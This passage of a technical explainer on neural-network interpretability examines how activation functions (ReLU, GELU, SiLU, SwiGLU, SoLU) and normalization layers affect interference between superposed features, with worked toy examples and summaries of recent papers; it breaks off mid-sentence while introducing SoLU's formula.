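# How activation functions and normalization layers handle interference between superposed features

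## Superposition, interference, activation functions and normalization

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, an activation vector. The length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, usually treat such a vector as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. In the standard model each feature has a direction in the space of activation vectors and, on any given input, a strength. With n features, directions w₁ to wₙ and strengths x₁ to xₙ, the activation vector is

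h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more than m features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that an attempt to read the strength of one feature also picks up others. Activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that a network applies between its linear steps, can remove small errors of this kind. Normalization layers rescale activation vectors to a standard size, which can shrink or enlarge the errors. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of activation function or normalization layer matters, and about whether a different activation function reduces superposition or only relocates it.

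### Signal and cross-talk

To read feature i, a later layer takes the dot product of h with some readout direction vᵢ. Putting the sum above in place of h gives

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ, where the sum runs over every j other than i

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the part with xᵢ the signal and the sum over the other features the cross-talk. They add a residual for anything in h that the features leave out. Under their definition, features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. Without the recovery condition, any set of overlapping directions would count.

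No arrangement of more than m directions in m dimensions can remove the overlap. For n directions of length one, the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct directions is at least n(n − m)/m. For five directions in a plane, the minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon attains. In high dimensions the individual overlaps can be very small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, but many small overlaps can still add up.

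In practice, sparsity keeps the sum of cross-talk terms small. Sparsity is the probability that a given feature is absent from an input; most texts, for example, don't mention a dog. When sparsity is high, most of the xⱼ are zero on any one input, and so are most of the cross-talk terms. With a purely linear readout, sparsity is only a partial fix, because even one active feature produces a false reading on every inactive feature whose readout direction overlaps with it.

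Superposition is also one explanation for polysemantic neurons, a long-standing problem in interpretability. A neuron here is a single coordinate of a layer that has an activation function. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie exactly on the axes of two neurons and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and others in which random initialization and regularization leave polysemantic neurons in networks wide enough to give each feature its own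 dimension. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and counting such neurons doesn't measure it.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, two features stored in a single number, shows what a nonlinearity contributes. Features A and B are each present (strength 1) with probability p and absent (strength 0) otherwise, independently of each other. A has the direction +1 and B the direction −1, so the stored number is h = A − B. The readout uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, to estimate A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). For comparison, the best linear readout of A is p + h/2.

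| Present | Probability | h | ReLU readout of A and B | Best linear readout of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | p |
| A only | p(1 − p) | +1 | 1 and 0 | p + ½ |
| B only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 | p − ½ |
| both | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 | p |

The ReLU readout is exact in every row but the last, where A and B cancel and both look absent. Its mean squared error on each feature is therefore p². The usual score for a readout is R², one minus the ratio of that error to the feature's variance, so that 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The variance of A is p(1 − p), which gives

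R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this comes to 0.89, at p = 0.01 to 0.99, and it tends to 1 as the features become rare.

The linear readout has no such luck. Its R² equals the squared correlation between A and h. The covariance of the two is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is ½ for every p. The table shows why rarity doesn't help: when only B is present, the linear readout of A is off by about a half, and this happens about as often as A itself occurs. The linear error shrinks in proportion to p, as the variance does, whereas the ReLU error shrinks in proportion to p². (For common features the ranking flips. Above p = ⅓ the linear readout has the better score.)

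The example comes from Shi and colleagues, who also compare it with not using superposition. A network could give the whole dimension to A and always report B as absent, with a total error of p. Storing both gives a total error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below one half. Researchers often test whether a layer represents a feature by fitting a linear readout, called a probe. Shi and colleagues warn that a low probe score does not necessarily mean the feature is absent.

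Three features in a plane behave much the same way when their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If one feature is present with strength t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, t, 0 and 0. If two features are present with strength t, each reads as t/2. If all three are present with strength t, the vector h is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features present. A nonlinearity at the readout can remove interference only if the inputs still produce different activation vectors.

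### The toy model

Those arrangements were chosen by hand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network to test whether training finds them. Most later work on activation functions and superposition starts from their set-up.

The input x is a list of n synthetic features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, squeezes x into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries. The transpose of the same matrix then expands h again, and a bias and a ReLU follow:

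x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between feature directions, so the weights show the interference directly. At every sparsity level, the baseline model, which has no ReLU, learns only the m most important features and gives each its own dimension. The ReLU version does the same when features are dense. With five features and two dimensions, it switches to storing four features as two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, as in the previous example, and stores all five as a pentagon at 90%.

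Elhage and colleagues explain the switch by splitting the loss according to how many features are active at once. As S approaches 1, inputs with one active feature or none dominate. When one feature is active, negative cross-talk adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. Positive cross-talk does add to the loss, but a negative bias can push small positive errors below zero, where the ReLU removes them too. The bias also weakens the signal. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a feature of strength 1 produces false readings of about 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two features further away. The ReLU removes the −0.81 readings without any bias. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' readings as well, but it would also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained models use a slight negative bias and compensate with longer feature vectors.

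All of this depends on knowing the features in advance, which is possible because the experimenters made them. In a trained language model the features are unknown, so researchers have to estimate their directions from activations or weights. The toy model's designers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Reading out stored features and computing with them

A nonlinearity can meet interference in two different places, and results about one don't automatically carry over to the other.

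In the toy model, the compressed vector h only stores the features and has no activation function. The model applies the ReLU at the output, after expanding h, to reduce the interference in each feature's value. There is one output per feature, so features don't have to share outputs at this step.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the MLP layers apply an activation function to individual neurons. An MLP layer first multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, which gives each neuron a weighted sum called the pre-activation. The activation function then acts on each pre-activation separately, and a second matrix maps the results to the layer's output. Each pre-activation is a readout of the incoming vector, with signal and cross-talk, so the activation function can filter interference here as well. But if the layer has fewer neurons than the features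 it works with, several features share a neuron, and the neurons' outputs form a new vector in which features overlap again. If cats and cars both drive one neuron to the value 1, no function of that neuron alone can separate them, and the next layer has to compare several neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tried to model this situation by putting a ReLU on the hidden vector too, h = ReLU(Wx). When the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive, which moved the neurons into the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Reconstructing the input does not require hidden nonlinearities, so they switched to a task that does, computing the absolute value of every feature. This takes two ReLU neurons per feature if none are shared: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Small networks learned to compute absolute values for more features than they could have handled with separate neurons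 for each.

Computing features also takes more of a layer's capacity than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit on families of yes-or-no functions. Storing k such features takes on the order of log k dimensions, so a layer can hold exponentially many. Under assumptions about depth and parameters, however, a layer of m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of them.

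### Why the neuron axes are special

In the linear part of a network, individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one can rotate every activation vector and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix without changing the network's behaviour. In the toy model, W and OW give the same outputs for any rotation O, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Word embeddings can be rotated in the same way, and so can the residual stream, the running vector to which each block of a transformer adds its output.

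A function that acts on each coordinate separately removes the freedom to rotate the axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the two results differ, the axes on which the function acts are distinct from all other directions. Interpretability researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its members.

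This gives features an incentive to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues studied a toy model with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden vector. For each solution they displayed, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. The neurons were monosemantic when features were dense, but as sparsity rose, more of them represented several features. The benefit of storing extra features can outweigh the incentive to align with neurons, and the shape of the activation function plausibly affects when this happens.

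### The functions

In the table below, a is a neuron's pre-activation (or, for functions that act on a whole layer, the vector with entries aᵢ), h is the vector entering an MLP layer, G and U are weight matrices, and ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Name | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, a) | Passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. |
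| GELU | a·Φ(a), with Φ(a) the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a | Smooths the corner of ReLU and lets small negative values through. |
| SiLU | a·σ(a) | Does the same with the sigmoid as its weight, and a wider smooth region. |
| GLU | σ(Gh + b) ⊗ (Uh + c) | Multiplies one linear projection of the input by a gate between 0 and 1 that another projection computes. |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(Gh) ⊗ (Uh) | Uses SiLU as the gate, which can exceed 1 or fall slightly below 0. |
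| SoLU | aᵢ·exp(aᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) | Multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, so that neurons compete. |
| LayerNorm | g ⊗ (a − μ)/s + b, with μ the mean and s the standard deviation of the entries of a | Centres the vector and brings it to a standard size, then applies a learned gain g and bias b. |
| RMSNorm | g ⊗ a/RMS(a), with RMS(a) the square root of the mean of aᵢ² | Brings the vector to a standard size without centring it. |

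The first three functions are closely related. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives GELU from a neuron whose input a is randomly multiplied by 1, with probability Φ(a), or by 0. The average output is a·Φ(a). The paper also gives the approximation a·σ(1.702a), which makes GELU nearly a SiLU with a steeper gate. All three functions agree far from zero but differ near it, where small amounts of interference arrive, and this difference makes leakage through the smooth functions an issue. Elhage and colleagues derived the softmax linear unit (SoLU) from the GELU approximation by replacing the sigmoid with a softmax.

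A gated layer needs three weight matrices where an ordinary MLP layer needs two, so when Shazeer (2020) tested several gated versions in a mid-sized transformer in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, he cut their hidden units by a third to keep the comparison fair. After full training, the log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A version with a GELU gate did slightly better, at 1.633. Shazeer did not choose these layers for their effect on interference, and he offered no explanation for their success, which he credited to "divine benevolence".

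Normalization was introduced to stabilize training. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) computed the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons in a layer, separately for each input, so multiplying an input by a constant doesn't change the result. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (RMSNorm), Zhang and Sennrich (2019) hypothesized that this insensitivity to scale was useful and that centring was unnecessary. Dropping the mean gave comparable results and cut running time by 7 to 64%, depending on the model. The two methods are identical, apart from gain and bias, when the mean is already zero. Unlike an activation function, RMSNorm without its gain divides the whole vector by a single number. It therefore commutes with rotations and favours no neuron axes, but it makes each feature's reading depend on the size of everything else in the vector.

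### What current language models use

Most current open language models use SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Index-1.9B uses both, and its developers describe its design, which they took from Meta's Llama models, as mainstream (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLP layers, gated units have largely displaced ReLU and GELU, and the most common is SwiGLU, used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 to these examples. One exception is Google's Gemma, which uses a GELU gate (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026).

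The position of the normalization also matters. In the Llama family, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes in detail, RMSNorm comes before each attention and MLP block, and the block's output is added to the unnormalized residual stream. The stream H becomes H + F(RMSNorm(H)), where F is the block. An MLP layer in such a model therefore takes features from a rescaled vector and passes them through a smooth gate and a multiplication. The toy model has one hard ReLU and no normalization, so applying its results to deployed models requires further argument or experiment.

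### Three views

One view is that the shape of an activation function's cutoff near zero determines how much interference survives. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a student project, makes the broader claim that the activation function is key to how superposition occurs. The designers of SoLU started from a different idea, that competition between neurons can reduce superposition itself by making it harder to spread a feature over many of them. Their results then led them towards a third view, that changing the activation function only moves superposition elsewhere, because a normalization layer placed after it can restore the small, spread-out activations that the function had suppressed.

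## The view that the cutoff near zero decides: ReLU, GELU and SiLU

The case for the cutoff starts from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which uses superposition only when it has a ReLU at its output. They conclude that the interference "requires nonlinear filtering", and ReLU filters bluntly, by setting every negative input to zero. If superposition is worthwhile only because the activation function deletes interference, then a function that deletes less of it should make superposition less worthwhile, and the sharpness of the cutoff should matter more than any other property of the function.

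The first part of this argument is solid for toy models. The last step is weaker, because a network's need for some nonlinearity doesn't show that a hard one works better than a soft one, and GELU and SiLU are nonlinear too. The numbers below for how much a soft cutoff leaks are calculated from the functions' formulas, not taken from published experiments.

### Three features in a plane

In the earlier example of three feature directions at 120 degrees, when only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its pre-activation is 1 and those of the two absent features are each −0.5. The last row of the table adds a small positive interference of 0.1, which this arrangement doesn't produce.

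| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the active feature) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| −0.5 (each silent feature) | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 (small positive interference) | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.052 |

In cases where ReLU is exact, GELU leaves an error on each inactive feature equal to 18% of GELU's own signal, and SiLU leaves an error equal to 26% of SiLU's. So far, the view that the cutoff near zero decides how an activation function handles interference seems right.

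The last row fits this view less well. ReLU passes positive interference in full, while the smooth functions roughly halve it. Even after allowing for their weaker signals, the error is 6% of the signal for GELU and 7% for SiLU, against 10% for ReLU. If small errors are positive as often as negative, the smooth functions can have slightly lower error overall. For normally distributed interference with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the mean squared error on a silent feature, divided by the squared signal, is 0.0050 for ReLU, 0.0047 for SiLU and 0.0036 for GELU.

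The cutoff view holds for ReLU once a bias is added. If 0.1 is subtracted from every pre-activation, ReLU turns all interference up to 0.1 into zero. GELU and SiLU can't do this, because each crosses zero at a single point. With the same bias, a silent feature with interference of exactly 0.1 reads as zero, but a silent feature with no interference now reads as about −0.05, and the errors for interference of −0.5 grow slightly, to −0.16 for GELU and −0.21 for SiLU. ReLU outputs zero for every input at or below zero, and when features are sparse, most readings should fall in that range.

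As in the pentagon, the bias also lowers the correct reading, here from 1 to 0.9. Longer feature vectors can make up for this at only one feature strength. If the vectors grow until a feature of strength 1 reads as 1 again, and the bias grows with them, a feature of strength 0.5 reads as 0.44 and any feature weaker than 0.1 reads as 0.

### Near zero and far from it

All three functions have the form f(x) = x·g(x), where the gate g rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies g(−x) = 1 − g(x). For ReLU the gate is a step, for GELU it is Φ and for SiLU the sigmoid. Splitting off the gate's value at zero, which is one half, gives

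f(x) = x/2 + x(g(x) − ½)

The second term is even, meaning that it takes the same value at x and at −x. The three functions therefore share the same linear half and differ only in their even part. For ReLU the even part is |x|/2, which cancels the linear half exactly when x is negative. For the other two, the standard expansions Φ(x) ≈ ½ + x/√(2π) and σ(x) ≈ ½ + x/4 give, for small x,

GELU(x) ≈ x/2 + 0.40x²

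SiLU(x) ≈ x/2 + x²/4

Near zero, GELU and SiLU mostly halve their input, whatever its sign. At x = 0.1, for example, the quadratic term contributes only 0.004 of GELU's output of 0.054. If all of a layer's pre-activations were this small, the layer would be almost linear and would filter out almost no interference, however sparse the features.

Far from zero, by contrast, GELU and SiLU approach ReLU. For large negative x, GELU(x) is close to −exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) and SiLU(x) is close to x·exp(x), so both approach zero, GELU much faster. The split above also implies f(x) − f(−x) = x, so for positive x each function falls short of x by the size of its leak at −x. GELU's lowest value is −0.17, near x = −0.75, and SiLU's is −0.28, near x = −1.28, so the leak from negative interference is bounded, while the signal can grow without limit.

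### The scale of the pre-activations

A layer can exploit that ceiling by making its pre-activations larger. Multiply the three readings by 10, to get 10, −5 and −5. GELU's outputs are then 10 and about −0.0000014, and SiLU's are 9.9995 and −0.033. Both now act almost like ReLU. The change is gradual, and slower for SiLU:

| Scale | Pre-activations | GELU's leak, share of signal | SiLU's leak, share of signal |
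|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 18% | 26% |
| 2 | 2, −1, −1 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 5, −2.5, −2.5 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10 | 10, −5, −5 | below 0.0001% | 0.3% |

Larger pre-activations also reduce the smooth functions' advantage on small positive interference. At scale 10, an interference of 0.1 becomes 1, and GELU's output of 0.84 is 8% of the signal, up from 6% at scale 1 and closer to ReLU's 10%.

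More generally, f(kx)/k = x·g(kx), so scaling the input up by k and the output down by k makes the gate k times steeper. The result differs from ReLU(x) by at most 0.17/k for GELU and 0.28/k for SiLU.

An MLP layer can do this, because training can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by k and divide its output weights by k. With ReLU, this changes nothing, because ReLU(kx) = k·ReLU(x) for positive k. With GELU or SiLU, it sets how sharp the cutoff is, separately for each neuron. The network can therefore partly learn the sharpness of the cutoff, though many training recipes penalize large weights, and the size of the incoming vector depends on the normalization before the layer.

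The toy autoencoder can't freely enlarge its pre-activations by lengthening its feature vectors, because its activation function comes last and the output has to match the feature's own value. A pre-activation of 10 for a feature of strength 1 would produce an output of about 10, with no later matrix to shrink it. In the arrangement at 120 degrees and without a bias, an output of 1 requires a pre-activation of about 1.14 with GELU and 1.28 with SiLU, and the leaks are then −0.16 and −0.22. A toy model with the activation function at its output therefore tests the smooth functions at a scale where they filter poorly, so it is a doubtful guide to MLP layers.

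*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also finds, in a related problem, that a large enough scale can compensate for a soft cutoff. The paper studies when a layer makes it easier to separate one class of samples from the others with a flat boundary, and treats ReLU, GELU and SiLU as one family. Its main construction feeds pairs of opposite pre-activations into the activation function and needs a scale factor above a threshold proportional to the depth of the function's dip below zero. ReLU has no dip, so any positive scale works, whereas GELU and SiLU need a sufficiently large one. The theorem concerns classes of samples rather than packed features, so it supports the general point about scale but is not direct evidence about superposition.

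### GELU as a smoother ReLU

A common reply to the cutoff view is that GELU is mostly a smoother ReLU, except possibly near zero, where it behaves more like a quadratic. The first part is well supported, since GELU approaches ReLU as its inputs grow in magnitude. The region near zero needs closer examination because a quadratic isn't simply a worse cutoff.

Suppose two GELU neurons have opposite input weights and the next layer adds their outputs. Their linear terms cancel, leaving about 0.8x² near zero. An interference of 0.1 then produces 0.008, while a signal of 1 produces 0.68, so the error is 1.2% of the signal. With a single ReLU and no bias, the error would be 10%. The drawback of the GELU pair is that a large negative error becomes a positive one. For example, an interference of −0.5 produces 0.19.

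Squares also let a layer compute products, because (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, which is nonzero only when both features are present. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work by Scherlis and others in which a small number of neurons with purely quadratic activations approximately compute polynomials of degree two. A network could therefore benefit from keeping some GELU neurons in the soft region.

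Whether trained networks do so is an empirical matter, and Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, come closest to testing it. They replaced GELU with x·Φ(λx), where λ sets the steepness of the gate. At λ = 1 this is GELU, and as λ grows it approaches ReLU. It is also the function that an MLP layer gets by scaling its weights, with λ in the place of k. They trained one λ per layer, never letting it fall below 1, and obtained these averages across each network:

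| Network and data | Average learned λ |
|---|---|
| Small MLP, tabular data | 2.5 to 8.7 |
| Small MLP, images of clothing | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network, images | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| DeiT, a vision transformer, images | 1.2 |
| GPT-2, text | 1.0 to 1.2 |

This is weak evidence that soft gates suit transformers better, because GPT-2's average λ depended on where λ started. The average stayed at 1.00 when every layer began near 1, but ended at 1.24 when the layers began at values spread between 1 and 2. A λ of 1 is also compatible with a hard cutoff, since the weights can steepen the gate without a change in λ.

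Their replacement test is more informative. They took networks trained with GELU and substituted ReLU without any further training. If almost all pre-activations were far from zero, this would not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell by three to seven percentage points on the tabular and image tasks, for example from 95% to 92% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 67% on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. Trained GELU networks therefore depend on the soft region, though they keep most of their accuracy without it. When they instead raised λ gradually during training, towards a target of 160, the later swap reduced accuracy by at most two points, but raising λ itself lowered accuracy on the tabular task from 85% to 81%.

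GPT-2's predictions, by contrast, deteriorated severely after the swap, with or without gradual hardening. This is puzzling, because at λ = 160 the function never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.001. The explanation may be that Pérez-Corral and colleagues ran the swap on the checkpoint with the best validation score, which could have come well before λ reached its target. The result suggests that small pre-activations matter in GPT-2, but it doesn't show what they carry. The experiment measured accuracy and prediction error, not interference, and the soft region could hold useful computation as well as noise.

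### Interference over many layers

A small leak in one layer might be harmless by itself but ruin a deep network if later layers amplify it. Hänni and colleagues analyse this for networks that compute with superposed features instead of only storing them. In their setup, each feature is either present or absent, and at most s features are present on any input. A layer represents a feature with interference ε if some linear readout with a bias recovers the feature's value to within ε on every input.

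Hänni and colleagues' basic task is to compute, for every pair of m features, whether both are present. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, but covering every pair this way takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the answer for one pair, they average over all neurons connected to both of its features. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, and averaging reduces this interference. For a fixed level of interference, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are also in superposition, it has to grow roughly as √m.

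When such layers are stacked, the interference left by one layer enters the next, and the total error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues prevent this with error-correction layers, which take a vector of superposed features and return the same features with the interference reduced by a large factor, provided it was small enough to begin with. They prove that a network that alternates the two kinds of layer, with on the order of m^(2/3) neurons per layer (for a fixed s, ignoring logarithmic factors), can emulate a logical circuit with m features per layer. The circuit can be as deep as any fixed power of m, and the network is twice as deep as the circuit. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which few features are present at every step.

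These theorems are for ReLU networks. The scale argument and the bounds above imply that such networks also exist with GELU and SiLU, though the theorems themselves don't cover this. Because GELU(kx)/k stays within 0.17/k of ReLU(x), replacing every ReLU in a finite network with GELU and rescaling the surrounding weights can make the change in the output as small as desired. For example, the neuron for a single pair has a pre-activation of −1, 0 or 1 when zero, one or two of its features are present. ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 1, and plain GELU into −0.16, 0 and 0.84. With k = 10, GELU gives 0, 0 and 1 to more than ten decimal places. So a deep network with a soft cutoff can still correct its errors at the same width, if its weights can be large. The theorems don't establish whether training finds such weights, even for ReLU.

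Hänni and colleagues cite what they call weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small, which uses GELU, a smooth activation function. When Heimersheim and Mendel moved an activation vector a short distance, the model's outputs barely changed, as one would expect if later layers removed small errors. The experiments don't show which part of the network removes the errors.

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that ReLU makes interference accumulate. Suppose the interference on an inactive feature is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. In a linear network, positive and negative errors cancel on average. ReLU removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the average output becomes s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Zhou calls this a ratchet because each step shifts the output in the same direction, and the shifts add up as the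 network combines more features.

The formula for the average is correct, but it assumes no bias. A bias of −2s reduces the average output to about 0.0085s, 47 times less. A later bias can also subtract whatever part of the drift is constant across inputs. Zhou also claims that random variation in the alignment between groups of features raises the average drift, but the proof relies on a square root being convex, and square roots are concave. The printed second derivative is missing a minus sign, and restoring it reverses the inequality wherever the variance stays positive. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains placeholder acknowledgements, so the rest of its mathematics deserves caution too.

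For smooth activation functions, Zhou only conjectures that the ratchet persists, in a softer form, because it comes from the asymmetry of the function and not from its sharp corner. For a single GELU neuron one can check this directly. The average output is

s²/√(2π(1 + s²))

which is ReLU's drift multiplied by s/√(1 + s²). It is always positive, so the conjecture holds at this level. But at s = 0.1 the drift is only a tenth of ReLU's, at s = 1 it is 71%, and at s = 5 it is 98%. Where interference is small, a soft cutoff produces less drift than a hard one. This counts against the idea that sharper is always better, although it says nothing about how the drift adds up over many layers.

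Zhou's experiment doesn't settle that either. It used Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes images and text, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few learned features. Zhou added up several feature directions and measured how strongly other features activated in the autoencoder. These false activations were negligible when few directions were added and rose abruptly as more were added, sooner when the features were related. The ReLU was in the autoencoder, not the language model, and Zhou didn't test a smooth function for comparison.

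Zhou raises the objection that deeper networks should fail sooner if the ratchet ran unchecked, and they don't. To explain this, Zhou hypothesizes that MLP layers reset the interference by spreading the vector over many more neurons and filtering it there. The error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues show that ReLU layers can do something similar, at least for sparse features that are either present or absent.

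### Interference in the weights

Superposition affects weights as well as activations. If two layers both store features in overlapping directions, multiplying out the matrices between them connects every feature in one layer to every feature in the other, including unrelated pairs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these unwanted connections, which they call interference weights, in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

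They reinterpret the toy autoencoder as a network that tries to copy each of 100 features to its own output through 20 dimensions. The entries of WᵀW are connections between features, and removing them one at a time shows whether each one lowers or raises the error. When they trained two models from different random starts, the useful connections were significantly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a second model with a more complicated target, useful and harmful connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones couldn't separate them.

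Both of their models use ReLU throughout, so they provide no evidence about what a softer cutoff would do. Two incidental observations fit the idea that ReLU shapes the interference. In a fully trained model with extremely rare features, the interference weights stayed below an upper limit, as expected if the bias removes positive errors up to a certain size and training keeps the overlaps below that size. In a model with two groups of features that never occur together, some connections between the groups were very large and negative, which produces the kind of error that ReLU sets to zero. These explanations are conjectures, and testing them would require a comparison with GELU.

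*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) extends the question to a trained transformer with one layer and no normalization. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a more interpretable substitute, multiplied out the connections between tokens, features and predictions, and measured how each connection affected the model's predictions. In one example, the model has to predict the final E of ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any prediction favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection is pure interference and does harm whenever it has an effect.

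It still does very little damage. Other paths through the network lower the probability of "utions" and raise that of E, and the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives "utions" a probability near zero. The pattern is widespread. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the predictions raised the model's error by only 0.01 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

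The study examines only one trained network, so it can't isolate the role of the activation function. But the direct path from "IN" to "utions" is linear and bypasses the MLP layer, so no cutoff near zero, however sharp, acts on this interference. The network still suppresses it because other contributions to the output outweigh it.

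## The view that competition between neurons reduces superposition: softmax linear units

The final softmax of a language model makes tokens compete for probability, which is why the false prediction "utions" did little harm. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) brings the same kind of competition into the MLP layer by making each neuron's output also depend on the pre-activations of the other neurons. Its designers at the AI company Anthropic hoped this would reduce superposition by aligning features with single neurons.

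### Why put features on single neurons?

To understand an activation vector, researchers have to break it into parts that make sense separately. These parts are the neurons themselves if each feature has its own neuron, but if features lie in overlapping directions across many neurons, researchers have to find those directions first. Elhage and colleagues expected avoiding superposition during training to be easier than untangling it afterwards. They also suspected that many architectures perform about equally well but differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse engineer. If so, researchers could choose one that is easier to reverse engineer.

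If networks use superposition because it lets them represent more useful features, then preventing it should make them perform worse. The designers accepted this risk and looked for changes that would reduce polysemanticity without a large loss in performance.

However, reducing polysemanticity is different from reducing superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer where this is the case, an activation function that favours the neuron axes could make the neurons less polysemantic even though there is no superposition to remove. And in a layer with more features than neurons, a neuron can respond strongly to one feature and still carry others weakly. We would expect less polysemantic neurons if SoLU reduces superposition, but finding them doesn't establish that it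 does.

### From GELU to SoLU

SoLU has three properties that might push features onto single neurons: lateral inhibition, approximate sparsity and superlinearity.

Lateral inhibition means that active neurons suppress one another, including neurons that must be active together to represent a feature spread over many of them. Approximate sparsity means that only a few neurons have outputs far from zero on any one input, which makes it hard to represent a feature with many neurons at once.

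An activation function is superlinear if a neuron's output grows faster than in proportion to its pre-activation. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues explain in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023) that such a function amplifies relatively high activations and suppresses low ones. It also penalizes features for sharing a neuron. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues explain in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) that when features a and b drive the same neuron, the neuron overreacts if both are present, because f(a + b) is larger than f(a) + f(b). For example, with f(x) = x·exp(x), the numerator of SoLU, one feature of strength 1 gives 2.7 and two together give 14.8, whereas their separate outputs add up to only 5.4. ReLU would give 1 and 2. This penalty applies only when the two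 features occur together, so it is weakest for sparse features, which gain most from superposition.

The formula comes from the approximation GELU(x) ≈ x·σ(1.7x). The sigmoid in it is already a small softmax, since

σ(x) = exp(x)/(exp(x) + exp(0))

This is the share that a neuron receives in competition with a single rival fixed at zero. SoLU drops the factor 1.7 and replaces the fixed rival with the real ones, the other neurons of the layer:

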